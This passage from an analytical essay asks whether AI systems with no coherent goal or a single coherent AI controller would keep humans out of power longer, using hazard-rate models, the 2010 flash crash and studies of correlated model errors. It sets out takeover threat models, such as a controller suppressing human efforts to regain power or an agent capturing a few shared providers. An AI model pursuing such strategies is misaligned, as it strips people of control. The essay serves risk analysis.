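The conditions would also not help people much if AI-run organisations met them first. A treaty between automated states might prevent war without giving any citizen a say, and a strong defence could protect an automated state from people who wanted to regain control of it. And whoever controlled a world government might become the coherent controller that people hoped to avoid.

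### What could they use as leverage?

People who agreed on a plan would still need a way to enforce it. Mowshowitz points out that they could no longer do so by refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could also help a state predict protests and break them up. The AI would not need a political aim to do this. A program whose only task was to prevent disorder might stop a march for human control just as it would stop a riot.

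People might keep other leverage, such as votes, property rights and physical control of machines. The flash crash in US financial markets on 6 May 2010 shows how useful control of a machine can be.

That afternoon, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade extremely quickly, bought the contracts at first, but then began to sell too and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

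For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If the traders then doubled the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared.

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the exchange automatically stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, but by then the market was rising.

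CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It also disputed how much the fund had contributed, saying the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest part of the fall. CME Group had an interest in defending both its market and its customer, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In June 2010, regulators approved a five-minute halt for individual stocks whose price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

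No trader had tried to cause the crash or planned to prolong it. The fund's program had only a rule about how much to sell, so it did not look for a way around the pause. A process without an aim can therefore be easy to interrupt. In this case, people also owned the exchange and had already installed the switch, and most traders stood to benefit from an orderly market.

However, the pause changed the price but not who ran the market, and computers went back to trading much as before when it ended. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) argues more broadly that being able to shut AI systems down does not guarantee that people will keep their influence.

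People may not be able to withstand a long shutdown of AI systems, which would weaken any threat to switch them off. A market can easily pause trading for five seconds, but a city cannot go without food for a month. Suppose a city has enough food for ten days and needs 30 days to organise deliveries without AI. Its threat to switch off the delivery system would not be credible. If it stored enough food for 40 days, it could carry out the threat, which would give it real leverage.

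### Could they run what they took back?

People could regain influence by keeping the machines and changing who gives the instructions, without having to do all the work themselves again. This should be easier if the AIs have no coherent goal, because a program that only plans deliveries has no preference about who owns it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a serious mistake, since AI might serve people's interests better than they could themselves.

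But people would need to know what instructions to give and whether the AIs had followed them. If checking required another AI, they would have to trust a system much like the one they were trying to control. AIs might also continue old policies after a change of owner. In the investment experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models that took over a badly managed fund kept steering it in the wrong direction.

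A town could prepare by having people run its water supply for one week each year, with AI allowed only to give advice. The exercise would show which jobs nobody knew how to do and which machines people could not control. It would cost money and probably make the service worse that week, so a town under pressure to cut spending might cancel it after several uneventful years.

### Remedies

Besides measuring influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems. To limit AI's influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, bar AI systems from owning assets, and tax AI revenue to support people. Social norms could also discourage the use of AI that acts with too little accountability.

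Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". Companies gain more by evading a rule when the automation it forbids is more valuable, and a country that adopts strict rules when others don't may fall behind. Mowshowitz adds that an AI barred from owning property could use a willing human as a front. If nearly all work involved AI, it would also be hard to decide which revenue to tax. A human overseer who slowed the system down might soon lose their job.

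These are good reasons to expect evasion but not total failure. Governments collect a lot of tax from companies that try hard to avoid it. A stopgap is also worth having if it delays the loss of human skills and bargaining power while people look for something better.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates for citizens. Mowshowitz thinks much of this will happen anyway but will not solve the central problem. A delegate could still read a 2,000-page bill in minutes, explain how it would affect a particular family, and find thousands of other people with the same objection. But this would not give them any leverage if the government could ignore them, and the company that supplied the delegates might itself gain a lot of influence.

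Later proposals deal more directly with who controls the AI. Supporters of a framework called Civic AI want communities to have many small systems that they can own, inspect, correct and switch off. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested requiring AI companies to let customers adapt models to their own values. Either idea would give more people some control over the AI they use. Small local systems would struggle if they had to compete with much larger ones, but a school or a town council might not need the most powerful system available.

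*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, which they would have to invest. The law would let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that did not depend on a new government decision each year, although they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

The rule about spending would need to be stricter to preserve people's influence. Suppose each person receives $100,000, and both investments and the economy grow by 5% a year. Someone who spends all the returns gets $5,000 a year, but their capital never grows. After 50 years the economy is 11.5 times as large, so that person's share of it has fallen by 91%. Someone who spends only a fifth of the returns keeps 62% of their original share, but can spend only $1,000 in the first year.

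Aligning whole systems would mean ensuring that the economy, the state and culture together still serve people, which isn't guaranteed even if each AI does its own job correctly. Of the four remedies, this one comes closest to addressing the central problem of control without a goal, but it is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues call for basic research into it, drawing on fields such as ecology and institutional economics, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

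## Which would keep humans out for longer?

Whether people would stay powerless for longer under AIs with no coherent goal or under an AI that has one depends on how often each kind of control breaks down and how often a breakdown gives people their influence back.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an order in which no AI has a coherent goal has a 20% chance each year of being replaced by a new one, perhaps because a new generation of AI systems takes over most of the work. Each order would then last five years on average. Suppose also that one replacement in 1,000 returns power to people.

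The coherent controller is much more stable. It has a 0.1% chance of falling in any year, so it lasts 1,000 years on average. When it falls, people regain power half the time, perhaps because no successor is ready, and a similar controller takes over the other half.

The yearly hazard rate of human exclusion is then:

hazard rate = chance of an upheaval × share of upheavals that let people back in

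The chance that exclusion ends in a given year is therefore 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02%, under the goal-less order and 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.05%, under the controller. The chance that humans stay excluded for 1,000 years is 0.9998^1000, or 82%, under the goal-less order and 0.9995^1000, or 61%, under the controller.

| Type of order | Chance of upheaval each year | Upheavals that let people back in | Average length of exclusion | Chance that exclusion lasts 1,000 years |
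|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent controller | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 2,000 years | 61% |
| Goal-less | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 years | 82% |
| Goal-less | 20% | 1 in 400 | 2,000 years | 61% |
| Goal-less | 20% | 1 in 100 | 500 years | 14% |

The two orders would keep humans out for equally long if one replacement in 400 let people back in. Nobody knows whether the real rate would be closer to one in 1,000 or one in 100, and that difference determines which order would keep humans out for longer.

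Multiplying the yearly chances in this way assumes that the years are independent and equally risky. But a controller might learn from its early mistakes and face less risk later. If its hazard rate halved every century, exclusion would have about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and nearly the same chance of lasting forever. This is a version of the "lock-in escape velocity" that MacAskill describes in his essay for Forethought. A goal-less order could also become more durable with age if people gradually lost the skills they would need to take over.

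Uncertainty about the numbers also matters. If one in 1,000 and one in 100 seem equally likely, exclusion under the goal-less order has a 48% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 61% under the controller. But it is more likely than the controller's to last 5,000 years, at 18% compared with 8%, because a goal-less order that has already lasted a long time is probably the more durable kind. Uncertainty about the controller's numbers would raise its long-run chances in the same way.

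### Why goal-less control might last longer

People could try to overthrow a controller or make a deal with it, but a market has no leader to remove or negotiate with. The history of autocracies suggests that deals matter a lot. Geddes and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of autocracies that ended through an election or a rule change by insiders became democracies, compared with fewer than one in five of those that fell to force, such as a coup or an invasion.

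Rulers also had something to gain from giving way to democracy. About 60% of leaders whose regimes gave way to democracy escaped death, prison and exile, compared with 27% of those whose regimes gave way to another autocracy. These comparisons don't account for other ways in which countries where rulers negotiate may differ from countries where they don't.

An AI controller might be much harder to bargain with than a human dictator, though. It would not need a safe retirement, and it would have little reason to negotiate if it expected to win. A goal-less order might also be easier to stop than it looks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions could come to depend on a few cloud and model providers, which would create a single point of failure. Shutting down a handful of data centres could then stop an economy even if it had no ruler.

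The second advantage of a goal-less order is that it can survive the failure of individual parts, as stock markets do, whereas a fault at the centre of a controller could affect everything it runs. But the order would lose this advantage if its parts all failed together, which might happen if they run on similar models.

An AI-run economy with no coherent goal also doesn't have to preserve one, so its automated companies can change what they pursue every decade and still keep people out of power.

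The same freedom could let people regain power. A system that nobody controls might drift into a state where human judgment is useful again, or where companies find it convenient to give customers a vote. Over thousands of years it could pass through many such states, while a controller would try to avoid them.

However, competition would limit where the order could drift. Assadi imagines a civilisation spreading through space without coordination. Settlers who use resources for anything except making more settlers gradually lose out to those who don't, until agents whose main goal is to reproduce dominate. This drift leads away from human influence and towards a shared type of goal, although each agent would be spreading copies of itself and not working for the others. If maintaining human influence takes very few resources, as Christiano argues, competition would do less to stop the order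 from drifting back towards it.

Finally, people might not recognise an AI-run system as an opponent if it has no coherent goal. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story in which automated organisations build 10,000 free houses a day, and later 100,000. Many homeowners also receive free cars and yachts, which discourages them from supporting regulation, and some religious leaders call this a miracle. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because nothing seems to be going wrong.

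A controller could be just as hard to recognise. Geddes and colleagues point out that many autocracies hide their real rules behind formal democratic institutions, and an AI could hide its control behind elections and company boards. Critch's organisations give away yachts for a strategic reason, so they may not be entirely goal-less. Secrecy therefore seems a weak reason to expect either kind of order to last longer than the other.

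### Why it might end sooner

If no AI has a coherent goal, none will plan to stop humans from regaining power. Suppose a region spends 20 years training engineers, buying its own power stations and setting up a bank with human managers. Automated companies might lose a few customers at each step, but none would have a reason to consider the steps' combined effect. A controller that wanted to keep people powerless could recognize the plan and stop it in the first year.

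Programs with narrow tasks could still obstruct the plan, for example by fighting the sale of a power station to protect a utility's profits. Even if the plan succeeded, competition might undo it within a generation. If humans returned to power for only 20 years, that would be an interruption in their powerlessness, so the model should count only lasting returns.

A goal-less order might also exhaust something it depends on. Suppose 100 data centres owned by different companies draw cooling water from the same lake. Each company gains by drawing more, but together they might drain the lake. A controller that owned all 100 data centres could ration the water. Prices would encourage companies to conserve resources that somebody owned, but would do little to protect a lake that was free to use.

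This might not help people. In Critch's stories, the resources that run out are ones that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The order would then last longer than the people it excluded. If it did run out of something the machines needed, the surviving people would have little of that resource left too.

War could end an order in a similar way. Critch describes two countries that use automated defences to deter each other with the threat of all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions, falsely detects an attack, and starts a war that kills everyone. A single controller would avoid this danger because it would have no rival to deter. Such a war would shorten the life of the goal-less order, but it would not shorten human exclusion, because no one would survive to regain power.

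### When similar systems fail together

Suppose 100 AI-run companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 companies fail in the same year is practically zero. If all the companies use the same model and fail only because of a flaw in it, the chance is 1%.

Companies may have good reasons to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a shared scoring rule can look best to every organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. A bank that picks the most accurate model has no reason to consider whether other banks have picked it too.

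Using different models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests. On one test, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

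*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could have affected the result.

The effect on a whole system depends on how much of the error is shared. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of a group's average error:

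variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's errors, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not change.

Ross and colleagues estimated these quantities by asking seven models how they would trade in 64 situations, excluding the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value. The rest had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 would remain no matter how many models were added. By the formula, 100 models would have a variance of about 0.0101, making them only about twice as steady as one model, compared with 100 times as steady if their errors were independent. More capable models behaved more alike, but having the same developer made no significant difference.

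This similarity can be useful. When Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely than they did with traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, prices were then five to seven times as far from the true value as in the random market. Economies and institutions run by similar AI systems could therefore handle ordinary problems well and still fail badly when something misleads all the systems at once.

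Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether models are as alike as they seem. Models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, just as two students can both miss the hardest questions on an exam without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation in the data that Kim and colleagues had used disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

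They also found that this correction can hide real similarity. They judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so when they examined only OpenAI's models, a blind spot that all of them shared looked like a hard question, and the models seemed unrelated. Correlation appeared once they added models from other developers. Nobody can yet tell which explanation is right for the main data set.

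Whether an AI-run order survives depends less on why its systems fail than on whether they fail together. If every model fails in the same kind of crisis because the crisis is hard, the order is in as much danger as if the models all shared a flaw. The cause matters more for the remedy, because using different models would help with a shared flaw but not with a problem too hard for all of them.

Shared faults are also hard to find and repair. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that when similar systems all make the same mistake, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third checked the work. A bad initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

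If no AI has a coherent goal, it might be nobody's job to fix such a fault everywhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that dealing with failures that spread between agents will require changes that no single party can make. Competition could partly fix the problem, because companies without the fault would grow at the expense of the rest. But this works only if some of these companies exist and survive the crisis.

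A controller made of identical copies would be even more uniform. It could order a repair everywhere at once, but only if some part of it noticed the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models tended to overrate less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Copies that checked one another could miss a shared flaw in the same way.

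Shared errors could also help keep people out. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 simulated employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer ranked applicants using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and the experiment did not consider how many jobs each applicant could accept. But people trying to regain a place in an AI-run economy might find that if one bank or supplier refused them, nearly all the others would too.

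Similarity between AI systems would therefore make small, local returns rarer but a general collapse more likely. Suppose that a shared fault adds a 0.5% yearly chance of collapse to the goal-less order in the first example, and that one collapse in ten lets people back in. The chance that exclusion lasts 1,000 years falls from 82% to 50%, below the controller's 61%. Such numbers have little evidence behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence of correlated failures among AI agents in real use remains limited.

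### Takeover by a coherent agent

Takeover by a coherent agent would end goal-less control but probably not human exclusion, unless the agent's goal favoured giving people their influence back.

Finnveden and colleagues argue in their report for Forethought that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a very stable state will eventually enter one. If a system in which no AI has a coherent goal lasts long enough, it will therefore probably come under a controller that does have one, or settle into some other arrangement that rarely changes.

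The model can include this. Suppose a controller has a 0.1% chance each year of taking over the goal-less order, and that its own hazard rate afterwards is the same as before:

| Replacements that let people back in | Chance that exclusion lasts 1,000 years, without takeover | With takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 74% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 27% |

A takeover shortens humans' exclusion if they had very little chance of regaining power under the goal-less order, because the controller that replaces it is more likely to let them back in. If humans often regained power under that order, a takeover makes their exclusion last longer. In both cases, whether humans are excluded in the very long run depends mainly on the controller, because the goal-less order is unlikely to last that long.

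The weaknesses that could bring down a goal-less order might also help an agent take it over. If most companies used similar models, an agent that learned how to mislead one model could mislead nearly all of them. If the companies all relied on a few providers, the agent would only need to capture those providers.

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a bad lock-in could develop gradually, even if no one starts with a grand long-term aim. In one of Critch's stories, three fast-growing organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. They still have no common goal, but each now has a secure territory. If each began to use its territory to pursue a stable goal, people would face three coherent controllers.

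Some goal-less orders might resist takeover for a very long time. For example, rival powers might stay in balance because they find defence much easier than attack. Finnveden and colleagues would probably reply that an order in which takeover is permanently unlikely is already stable in at least one respect. That is true, but a balance of power can be stable without anyone aiming to preserve it.

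The change could also go the other way. A controller might lose its goal or split into rival parts, leaving factories and agencies that keep running without people. So if a controller falls and people don't get back in, the result could be goal-less control instead of another controller.

### How often would upheaval let people back in?

For a controller, the closest evidence comes from human autocracies. Slightly fewer than half of those that ended between 1946 and 2010 became democracies, which is close to the model's figure of one in two. But the share varies widely by period and type of autocracy. Autocracies became more likely to give way to democracy after the Cold War, while autocratic monarchies ended in eight countries and only one of those countries replaced its monarchy with a democracy.

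All of these countries also needed people to run them. An AI controller's successor might not, so the share of falls that let people back in could be much lower than half. If it were only one in ten, exclusion under the controller would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The goal-less order would then match it only if fewer than one replacement in about 2,000 let people back in.

There is almost no direct evidence about a goal-less order. The industrial revolution did not bring back foraging, but that is a single upheaval. To be 95% confident that fewer than one replacement in 400 would let people back in, an observer would need to see about 1,200 replacements in a row without a return. If each year had a 20% chance of a replacement, this would take about 6,000 years.

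Smaller upheavals could provide evidence much sooner. If 1,000 highly automated companies each changed their main AI system every five years, researchers could study 1,200 changes in six years. They could record how often people regained control of important decisions after a change of system, a bankruptcy or a long outage. They could also check whether this happened more often where companies used different models or kept staff who knew how to do the work.

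Such a study would still be an imperfect guide to the whole economy. A single company that brings people back has to compete with automated rivals, so returns might be less common in the study than after a crisis that affected everyone. But people can return to one company because others still employ and train them, which would no longer be true once people had lost influence everywhere. The researchers would also have to wait years, perhaps ten, to see which returns lasted, because people who run a company for only a week during an outage have not regained much influence.
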